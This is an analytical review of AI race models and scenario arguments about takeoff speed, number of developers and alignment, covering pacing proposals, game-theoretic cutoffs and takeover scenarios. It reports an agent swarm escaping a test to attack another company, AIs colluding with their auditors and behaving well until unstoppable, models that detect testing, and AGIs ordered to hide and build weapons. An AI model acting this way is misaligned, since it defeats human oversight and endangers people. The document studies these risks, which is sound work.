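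There is a little behavioural evidence on laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the first half of the mechanism, that falling behind makes players reckless, but an effect of position alone doesn't show whether that recklessness grows with enmity.

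The third factor in this model, the severity of the tradeoff between safety and performance, also interacts with enmity. Making a powerful technology safer can increase the overall danger, through an effect economists call risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues calculate what happens when one player is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster each time, neither player uses it at any stage. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are tied. Below 17%, they always use it. Reducing the risk of a single deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, because players would start deploying a version they had previously avoided.

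At an enmity of 0.6 the same thing happens, but at higher levels of risk per deployment, because players are more willing to gamble. Over a wider range of risk levels they are already using the most powerful version, so improving its safety makes them safer. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between rivals who are fairly relaxed about losing than between enemies. This makes it hard to score technical safety and international tension separately, because whether a safety improvement raises or lowers risk depends on the level of tension. This isn't an argument against safety research, because a large enough improvement reduces the risk at any enmity. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small advances until they add up to a large one.

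They also extended the model to more than two players, and both results held. With three players, the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and performance can also be two leaders and one laggard.

### What a race model can establish

These models can prove that separability fails under plain assumptions. The 50% example assumes that precautions slow a team down, that each team pursues its own interest, and that teams prefer their own success to a rival's. It doesn't require anyone to be irrational or either factor to alter the other. In the table, the 50% appears only at enmity 1, where the preference for one's own success is extreme. That is the example's least realistic feature, but a milder preference is enough when there are more teams. Starting from four teams at enmity 0.25, doubling the number of teams, the enmity, or both gives the same four numbers. Anyone who claims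 that the number of developers and their hostility can *always* be scored separately has to say which of these assumptions is wrong.

We can't tell from these models how large the interaction is in the real world. In the first table it ranges from −25 to +50 percentage points as μ goes from 1 to 2, and nobody knows how to measure μ for AI development. Enmity is a ratio of preferences that governments and companies have no reason to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and use scientists' confidence as a rough guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that luck might have decided a race at that stage. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American planners to forecast when they would finish. The same reasoning implies that openness between AI developers could help early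 in a race and do harm near its end, but we can't use it to predict when the change would happen. Gan, whose model produces the most concrete figures, describes its inputs as a scenario rather than estimates.

Comparing the models is more informative than reading numbers off any one of them. In the 2013 model and both of its successors, raising enmity never reduces the risk. An assessor can therefore safely treat enmity as bad without knowing the other factors, although the size of its effect depends on them. Changes in information, relative position or the safety of a single deployment can either raise or lower the risk. Adding developers nearly always raises it, and the exception is small. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against changing their minds too much because of any specific model, including theirs.

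In most of these models, developers cannot change the speed of development partway through. In the 2013 model and its smoothed version, each competitor chooses its precautions once, and in Stafford and colleagues' version, knowledge grows at a rate that no player can alter. Real developers can speed up or pause, as the two firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and whether safety research keeps up with them then becomes another risk factor.

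## Race models over time: how fast capabilities move relative to safety

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow down so that their models improve no faster than safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The swarm had about 700 agents, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). It did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with similarly poor alignment could have caused a catastrophe, which in his account requires both capability and poor alignment.

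His case for slowing down also depends on how capable AI is. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: have independent evaluators work inside each company, set common limits for companies in democracies, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

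Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let China catch up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had partly conceded the point about China, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but asked why anyone should trust the industry to restrain itself, especially the company that was winning. Others doubted the danger, including Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, who told ABC News that shortages of chips and data limit how far models can improve themselves.

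On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Whether a company would slow down on those terms depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

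### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated twelve days after Amodei's essay, in response to this debate. Unlike in the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, the two firms in their model can change speed at any time, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

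Disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face the same hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because a firm that has passed the threshold remains above it until safety catches up.

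A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Suppose that the hazard jumps to a constant λ above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on it. If they pace together at speed g, each firm's profit grows at rate g(α − β), and the whole stream is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. If they race together, profit grows at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as discounting does. The stream is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profit. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

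λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the extra growth the firms get by racing. With α − β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 if g is 0.5 and 0.01 if g is 0.9. If time is measured in years, two firms with the slower safety progress (g = 0.5) would both rather race than avoid a 4% annual chance of ruin.

This inequality compares two joint outcomes, but firms may prefer one and still end up in the other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria and find two cutoffs. The firms cannot pace together permanently below the lower cutoff, which is the same (1 − g)(α − β), because either could race alone and earn at least as much as it would in a joint race. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, because a firm slightly ahead of a racing rival gains by waiting on the threshold until the rival catches up. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

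The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each firm loses from its rival's progress. With g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, firms can get stuck racing at hazards between 0.05 and 0.10. Raising α to 0.5 and β to 0.4 leaves the joint comparison unchanged but widens that range to between 0.05 and 0.25.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle region, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down. Two level firms that slow down together would earn 0.40 each. Neither firm slows down, even though doing so alone would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5% and both would gain about 16% if they slowed down together.

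### A small danger can do more harm than a large one

The next table uses these cutoffs with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Each percentage is the chance of a disaster within 20 years if the firms start tied at the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Safety speed 0.5 | Safety speed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | Race: 10% | Race: 10% |
| 4% a year | Race: 55% | Pace: 0% |
| 7% a year | Race or pace: 75% or 0% | Pace: 0% |
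| 12% a year | Pace: 0% | Pace: 0% |

In the left column, raising the hazard from 4% to 12% a year eliminates the risk because firms won't tolerate the larger danger. They do tolerate the 4% hazard, which accumulates to more than a 50% chance of disaster, but only where safety progress is slow. In the second and fourth rows, disaster therefore requires both slow safety research and a hazard low enough for firms to tolerate. An assessor who scored only the annual hazard would rank those two rows in the wrong order.

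The word "race" in the left column needs a qualification. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot pace jointly forever, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that they race forever in every equilibrium only if they also discount the future steeply. In the 4% row, that means valuing a profit one year away at less than about 63% of the same profit today. More patient firms might find some other arrangement, such as taking turns.

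The starting point also matters. In the 12% row with r = 0.2, two evenly matched firms that begin above the threshold pause to let safety catch up only if the gap is less than about 1.4 years of full-speed development, a gap that safety research takes 2.9 years to close. If the gap is larger, they race, even at a hazard that would have kept them pacing from a safe start.

People in the pacing debate disagree about the size of this gap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about losing the lead, because the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. If Lifland is right about the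 time required, the outlook is discouraging, because companies are least willing to wait when the most safety work remains.

### What faster safety research can and cannot do

If the hazard is constant, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so sufficiently fast safety research makes firms pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that this result does not hold if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When g is close to 1, safety moves almost as fast as a racing firm, so the firm pulls away from it slowly and the danger builds up slowly. But the firm also gains little by racing instead of pacing. Because the danger and the gain shrink together, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1.

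With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.2, this happens if the hazard rises by no more than 0.02 a year for each year of full-speed progress above the threshold. If it rises by exactly 0.02 and the firms race, the chance of disaster within 20 years is 86% at g = 0.5, 33% at g = 0.9 and 4% at g = 0.99. Safety research therefore still makes the race much less dangerous here, but it can't be relied on to end the race.

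When the hazard rises with distance, firms with a lower discount rate r are easier to persuade to pace, because they care more about the worse dangers that come later in a race. Under a constant hazard, r does not affect either cutoff.

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but Amodei's first concern was that AI is raising it. With a top speed of v, the cutoffs become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. Suppose the speed of safety research, g, is 0.9, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. If AI doubles the top speed without speeding up safety research, the lower cutoff rises from 1% to 11% and the upper one from 2% to 22%. A 5% hazard, which used to rule out a permanent race, now rules out permanent pacing. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the cutoffs still double, because the gap between the two speeds does. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed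 limit, which would cap v directly, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research, g, as fixed, which is harder to reconcile with his argument. If researchers learn about dangerous behaviour mainly by studying models capable of it, g depends on how advanced the models are. A pause at a low capability level might then slow safety research almost to a halt, while a pause at a higher level might help it.

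### How soon rivals find out

A company's internal models are usually better than the ones it sells. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L before a firm's new capabilities become public, and assume those capabilities produce no profit or danger until then. A firm can race in secret for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The next table shows the longest lag at which firms can sustain joint pacing at a constant hazard, with α = 0.2, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2.

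| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% a year | 8 months |
| 6% a year | 1.4 years |
| 7% a year | 3.2 years |
| 9% a year | 9.8 years |
| 10% a year or more | Pacing works at any lag |

Openness about internal progress matters only in the middle rows, where it makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at any lag. At lower hazards firms race even if they can see everything, and at higher hazards they can pace without seeing anything recent.

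Embedded evaluators, Amodei's first step, would shorten the lag if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. Karpf compares them unfavourably with bank supervisors, who he says are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026, a summary of his article). In the middle rows, a firm already faces a penalty because its rival will start racing. In the first row, that threat deters nobody, so Karpf's objection is right.

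The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is doubtful, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test. If internal models are dangerous from the start, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns the profit. It then has less reason to cheat, but cheating does more harm.

### How long it takes to win

Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, but the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does. A careful team reaches it after W rounds of development, while a team that ignores safety is s times as fast and needs only W/s rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and the winner gets a large prize. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn more.

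When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe teams share it s times as quickly as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, teams would do better if they all acted safely, but copying one another leads them all to act unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, teams act safely anyway, so regulation changes nothing. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that enforcing safety reduces average payoffs.

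At a 60% risk of setback, unsafe teams dominate a short race, while safe teams and teams that copy their opponent's last move dominate a long one, because the benefits of each round then matter more than the distant prize. The length of the race also determines whether inspections work. In this model, a regulator who catches a team takes away only that round's earnings. That loss is trivial when the prize is close, and neither of the two thresholds depends on the chance of getting caught. In a long race, either a high enough chance of detection or a high enough risk of setback is enough to make unsafe teams rare. Someone who saw light penalties work while the prize was far off could therefore easily misjudge their effect near the end.

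The conclusion that regulation can do harm needs more caution because it is based on average payoffs to the competing teams alone. For them, a 50% gain in speed justifies almost a one-in-three chance of losing everything, but people outside the race might bear the losses without sharing the prize. Han and colleagues get the same results when a setback also hurts the other teams, but that version still leaves out everyone outside the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise count only their own lost profits, and the two economists note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace.

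### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In both of these models a large enough danger restrains the competitors. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race where it does not. Two states can deploy an AI that is worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I, and the AI is aligned with probability π. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

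leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Deploying first is better than following whenever πV exceeds I, regardless of D, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way. With π = 0.8 and I = 10, each side wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", because both sides rush to deploy in it although they expect to lose by doing so. A larger D widens the region without weakening the incentive to deploy first.

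Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back from a first strike survives if its enemy does the same, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The difference comes from Tan's assumption that if the follower waits, its rival will deploy at the same risk, so waiting achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits can keep both firms out of danger, at least for a while, so the hazard still affects its choice. Tan defends his assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. That may describe the last weeks before deployment, but it is much less convincing for a race lasting years, in which each side can see and respond to what the other does.

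The cancellation also depends on the two sides being equally careful. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, the value at which it wants to deploy falls from 12.5 to zero. If it thinks its rival's chance is 90%, the value rises to 25. A worse disaster therefore speeds up a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's, and holds back a state that trusts its rival's more.

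Tan applies the first case to the heads of AI companies, who have often justified competing by saying they would be more careful than others. Amodei's version is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company leads and others copy its practices. He concedes in his November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

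One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the AI's value with the loser. In the example with D = 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets 40%. With D = 1,000, the loser must get about 49%. A worse possible disaster therefore requires a more equal split.

### Language models and people in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play a version of Han and colleagues' race and compared them with people who had played the two-player game in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, every company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate reward. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine. The company in front at the end wins 100 points but may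 then lose everything. The probability of that loss is the share of its rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Companies that finish behind never face this risk.

The rules give these expected payoffs for two companies that each stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
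|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each company does best by matching its rival, so both can settle into safe development or both into unsafe development, much like pacing and racing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Companies stay safe, though, only if they expect their rivals to respond to unsafe development. In a nine-round race against a rival that never retaliates, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous condition.

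The people in the earlier experiment showed no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions. The table makes this less surprising, since matching the rival is the better reply in both. Their unsafe choices correlated instead with how the race had gone so far, including their own first move.

The seven language models had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to the risk level, their opponent's behaviour and their position in the race. In races with three to five companies, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors. How unsafe play varied with a company's rank depended on the model and its assigned persona.

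The number of companies may still matter. Pham and colleagues first tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but kept poor track of the race and miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or relabeling its two choices, could change what it did later even though the rules stayed the same. Differences between races with three, four and five companies may therefore partly reflect how well a model followed a more complicated game. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

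## Scenario arguments about takeoff speed, number of developers and alignment

The race models mostly stop when someone wins or a disaster happens. Scenario writers continue from there in prose. They imagine a world with, for example, a slow takeoff and many developers, and follow it step by step to an outcome. For each pair of factors among takeoff speed, number of developers and alignment quality, someone has argued that the effect of one depends on the other.

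Most of these arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

### More time, more hands

Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* contrasts two schools of forecasters. The school of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects one superintelligent AI to take over quickly. The school around the funder Open Philanthropy expects a fast but continuous takeoff, in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human ability. Forecasters who disagree about takeoff speed therefore usually disagree about the number of AIs too.

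Most people who write about takeoff regard a slow one as safer. Their case has four premises:

1. Developers can study weaker systems before they build dangerous ones.
2. What they learn still holds for the stronger systems.
3. Governments or other outsiders will notice when a project is going wrong, and can stop it.
4. People will use the extra time for precautions.

Few people dispute the first premise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept the general point that a slow arrival of superintelligence might let states and societies adapt.

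The usual objection to the second premise is that an AI far beyond human ability may not behave like the weaker one its developers tested. Smaller steps make a surprise less likely at each step, but more steps are needed. Twenty steps that each have a 1% chance of catastrophe have an 18% chance in total, which is worse than one leap with a 15% chance. The main advantage of small steps is that developers can stop after one that goes badly, but this depends on someone making them stop.

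In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends on the competence of one team. A slow takeoff gives institutions a chance to intervene, but their record is mixed. Physicists once checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and later whether particle collisions at CERN posed any threat. They found no serious danger in either case and the work went ahead, so nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been less clear. Both projects had one obvious threshold to cross, as a fast takeoff would, whereas a slow takeoff is more like climate change, where no single step looks decisive.

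The fourth premise may be the weakest. Every year that AI improves and nothing terrible happens makes the warnings sound more alarmist, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to cut back. Rendall and colleagues see the same complacency about nuclear weapons, where governments behave as if deterrence will always work because it has worked so far.

Extra time also lets more developers catch up. In *A Possible Future Decentralized AGI Proliferation*, a slowdown shortly before AGI gives hardware, know-how and nearly capable systems time to spread around the world. When the last breakthroughs come, nobody can keep them secret, and AGI becomes as hard to suppress as Bitcoin. The author thinks extinction is the most likely result. Even if most of the systems are benevolent, each new project or attempt to alter an existing system is another chance for a mistake. An AI that respects people's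 independence might not stop them from building a dangerous one.

More developers also means more competition, and how much that matters depends on the "alignment tax", the extra money, time and computing power needed to make a system safe. Most companies might accept a tax of 1%, but few will accept a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. A low tax matters in a fast takeoff because a careful company has to finish first, and in a slow one because every company has to bear the tax. An assessor can therefore count methods that lower the tax as good without knowing the takeoff speed or the number of developers. The value of efforts to restrain competition does depend on both, since they matter most when there are many competitors with time to undercut each other.

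In its strongest form, this argument seems to go too far. It claims that either a fast takeoff or a large number of developers is enough to create danger, because a fast takeoff leaves no time and many developers waste whatever time there is. Only a slow takeoff with few developers would then be safe. But a slow takeoff still looks safer on the whole, because it gives competent institutions a chance to make a difference. This benefit requires both time and competence, and an assessor can use a forecast of takeoff speed to estimate only the time.

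### Obedient AI with many owners

Better alignment sounds like an improvement in any world. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that it might not save us if many people have AI that reliably obeys them. His argument has four steps:

1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders. Obedience is probably easier to build than good values, and the people in charge like power.
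2. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first owner will find it hard to stop others from building AGI too, except by risky or bloody means. Herd calls such a step a pivotal act.
3. AGIs therefore spread to more and more owners, and become able to improve themselves. Whoever attacks first probably wins.
4. Eventually somebody attacks, and the result is disaster, possibly extinction or a permanent dystopia.

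In the third step, an owner orders an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons. If rivals might find the factories, the AGI can build them underground or far from Earth.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 22% over 50 years with five owners, and 63% in the first year with a thousand.

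One reply to Herd suggested a way around the first step, which is for a coalition of decent people to tell their instruction-following AIs to do the right thing. But everybody else could still give theirs different orders. Giving the first systems good values wouldn't remove the problem either, because, as another reply pointed out, people can easily strip those values out of a model whose weights are public and leave the obedience.

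The second and third steps are hard to reconcile. If attacking first wins, then the first owner can attack and prevent anyone else from building AGI, which is a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, then an attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing, and hasn't really won. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. People might put it off because it is bloody, until somebody worse does it with even more bloodshed. This reply makes the two steps consistent, but the argument then depends on the first owners' hesitation rather than on what their AI can do.

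The third step also assumes that attack beats defence. Herd cites a more systematic version by Eli Tyre. It requires a form of conflict that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can prepare for cheaply or quietly. Some people who replied to Herd thought biotechnology might be like this but most other fields are not. Rendall and colleagues report a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

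But defence can't be what keeps us safe today, because nuclear and biological weapons already favour the attacker. Deterrence is a better explanation, though Herd noted that the nuclear standoff has lasted "with only nine participants to date". One reply argued that more participants would strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face everyone else. The risk depends on the number of owners multiplied by each one's chance of attacking, so having ten times as many owners is safer only if each becomes less than a tenth as likely to attack. Deterrence might reduce the chance that much for an owner who expects retaliation, but in Herd's scenario the attacker hides first and expects none.

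Others thought that superhuman AI advisers would warn owners if treating the situation as winner-take-all was likely to end in disaster. This should help with owners who are frightened or confused, but it does little about an owner who wants to rule and thinks the odds are good, and the fourth step requires only one such owner. Another reply argued that the bad ending would come without a war, as people gradually handed decisions over to AI until most of the important players were AIs.

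Herd revised his conclusions after the discussion. Two days after posting, he added a fifth step, in which the first groups with AGI foresee this outcome and probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He also came to think that people could survive for a while if there were only a handful of superintelligences, controlled by a few governments. He hoped that those governments would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits. In a later comment on *A Possible Future Decentralized AGI Proliferation*, he answered the question in his own title with "probably yes if we allow proliferation", but said he wasn't sure and asked whether some stable balance might exist.

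Herd argues that poor alignment and a large number of owners are each deadly without the other. If he is right, solving alignment achieves little unless somebody also limits the number of owners. This made Herd wonder whether he should keep helping with alignment research.

The second step of his argument needs a fairly slow takeoff, because after a fast one the first owner of AGI could stop all the others. A slow takeoff is safer if alignment is poor, because it leaves time for corrections, but it may be more dangerous than a fast one if alignment is good, because it lets AGI spread. This reversal would hold only if the first owner in a fast takeoff can be trusted. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

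### One good system among several

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini take nearly the opposite view, tentatively preferring that several superintelligences, rather than one, shape the future. They call the question of how likely each outcome is the polarity problem.

Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, it has about a 10% chance of sharing our values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share our values, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that having a powerful minority of allies is better than relying on that 10% chance. They add that even if most of the systems are misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Their main reservation is that a long war between superintelligences could destroy humanity in the process.

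The disagreement with Herd is about how many of the systems must be well aligned. The next table gives the chance that people are safe with one system and with ten, assuming each system has the same independent probability of being well aligned.

| | 10% aligned | 50% aligned | 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Ten systems, one good one is enough | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
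| Ten systems, three must be good | 7% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Ten systems, six must be good | 0.01% | 38% | 99.8% |
| Ten systems, all must be good | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 35% |

Ten systems are safer than one at every level of alignment if a single good system can protect everybody, and more dangerous at every level if a single bad system can destroy everybody. Herd's case is the second, provided that "good" covers the owner's intentions as well as the AI's obedience. Which case applies depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

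In the rows in between, the effect of extra systems can depend on the alignment rate. If three of the ten must be good, extra systems slightly reduce the chance of safety at 10% alignment but greatly increase it at 50%. So at a 10% rate, the thought experiment favours many systems only if one or two good systems among ten would be enough.

This reversal is the opposite of the one in the invented example at the start, where extra developers helped when alignment was poor. The number of good systems can't explain that result if protection takes more than one or two of them. The explanation would need a different mechanism, such as misaligned rivals restraining each other or bargaining with people for support, and the coalition argument is an attempt to supply one.

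### Would rival AIs fail alike?

The table assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others', which is doubtful. If all ten systems are so alike that either all are aligned or none are, every row matches the first, and ten systems are exactly as safe as one.

Some expect rival AIs to be much alike even in a slow takeoff, because developers use similar methods and copy what works, so we would be lucky if any of these systems shared our values. Others reply that developers will keep trying different things as long as nobody knows how to align an AGI. They expect developers to copy a successful method as closely as they can once somebody finds one, so AIs would become similar mostly after similarity had become harmless.

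Another objection is that a world competent enough to align one system in ten would probably align most of them, and a less competent one would align none. It would then be unusual for exactly one of ten systems to be aligned. The objection has some force, since a laboratory that ignores safety advice will ignore it no matter how many others follow it, but such differences between laboratories also make a mixed outcome more likely.

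Similarity among the systems can raise or lower the chance of safety, though people usually treat it as a danger. If one good system is enough and each has a 10% chance of being aligned, similarity lowers the chance of safety from 65% to 10%. If all ten must be good and each has a 90% chance of being aligned, similarity raises the chance of safety from 35% to 90%, because one system can no longer go rogue while the others stay good. Anyone who believes Herd's account should therefore want every laboratory to use the same well-tested method, while anyone who relies on one good system to protect us should want variety.

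Similarity also affects how misaligned systems treat each other. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, note that systems with similar goals could pool their resources, so each would need less ability for them to take control. Optimists expect even dissimilar systems to bargain instead of fighting, perhaps by checking each other's code. Sceptics question whether one AI could understand another's code well enough to trust it, or know that no hidden copy would break the agreement.

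### Correcting mistakes before they matter

The third pair, speed and alignment, supplied the earlier example of jointly required factors. The claim that a slow takeoff makes imperfect alignment tolerable needs four premises:

1. Imperfectly aligned systems reveal themselves through small failures.
2. Developers can find out what went wrong and fix it.
3. The fixes keep working as the systems become more capable.
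4. Developers wait for the fixes.

In a fast takeoff, developers don't have time to notice and correct errors, so they have to get the first powerful system right. Herd accepts much of the argument, since he thinks a slow takeoff with obedient AI would let developers correct errors as they go.

One objection to the first premise is that a system that plans far ahead has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Clarke and Martin imagine an AI that runs a factory and colludes with the AI that audits it. People would learn from discovering the fraud, but if both systems expected to be caught, they would wait, and there would be no warning. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can already often detect when somebody is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

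In a follow-up on the third premise, Clarke and Martin ask how "hackable" alignment is, meaning how far developers can get by fixing each problem as it appears. If such fixes always work, a slow takeoff ends well. If they never work, many accidents happen early and may frighten people into stopping. The most dangerous case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems and give everyone confidence, but then fail on a system that already has a lot of power.

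In a slow takeoff, making alignment somewhat easier could raise the risk by removing the warnings. In a fast takeoff the same change hardly matters, because there is no time for fixes. This interaction is too complicated for the four patterns, because alignment difficulty has more than two levels and the middle one is the worst. An analysis with only two levels of each factor, such as "easy" and "hard", would miss the interaction completely.

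People don't always learn the right lesson from small disasters. An AI adviser that misleads a government could also reduce trust in that government and leave it less able to deal with the next failure. In one of Clarke and Martin's variants, early accidents do so much damage that nobody fixes the systems, even though they would have been easy to fix.

### A slow takeoff that still ends badly

Some people who expect a gentle takeoff imagine business continuing much as usual, only faster. The strongest reply grants them nearly everything. Suppose takeoff is smooth, power is widely spread, defences are good, and the first AIs are reasonably kind and agree to leave Earth alone. Suppose also that nobody has fully solved alignment or built permanent safeguards. The reply then has four steps:

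1. AIs copy and alter themselves, so later generations differ from the first and from each other.
2. Those that seize the most resources leave the most successors.
3. Kindness towards people costs resources, so it becomes rarer.
4. Ordinary people are too slow to compete and eventually lose their protection.

On this account, most biological humans die or die out within roughly 10 to 80 years of the takeoff, or have to change so much that most people today would find it sad. The economist Robin Hanson has described similar pressures with much less alarm. He thinks we live in a "dream time", a brief period in which wealth grows faster than population and people are rich enough to be generous.

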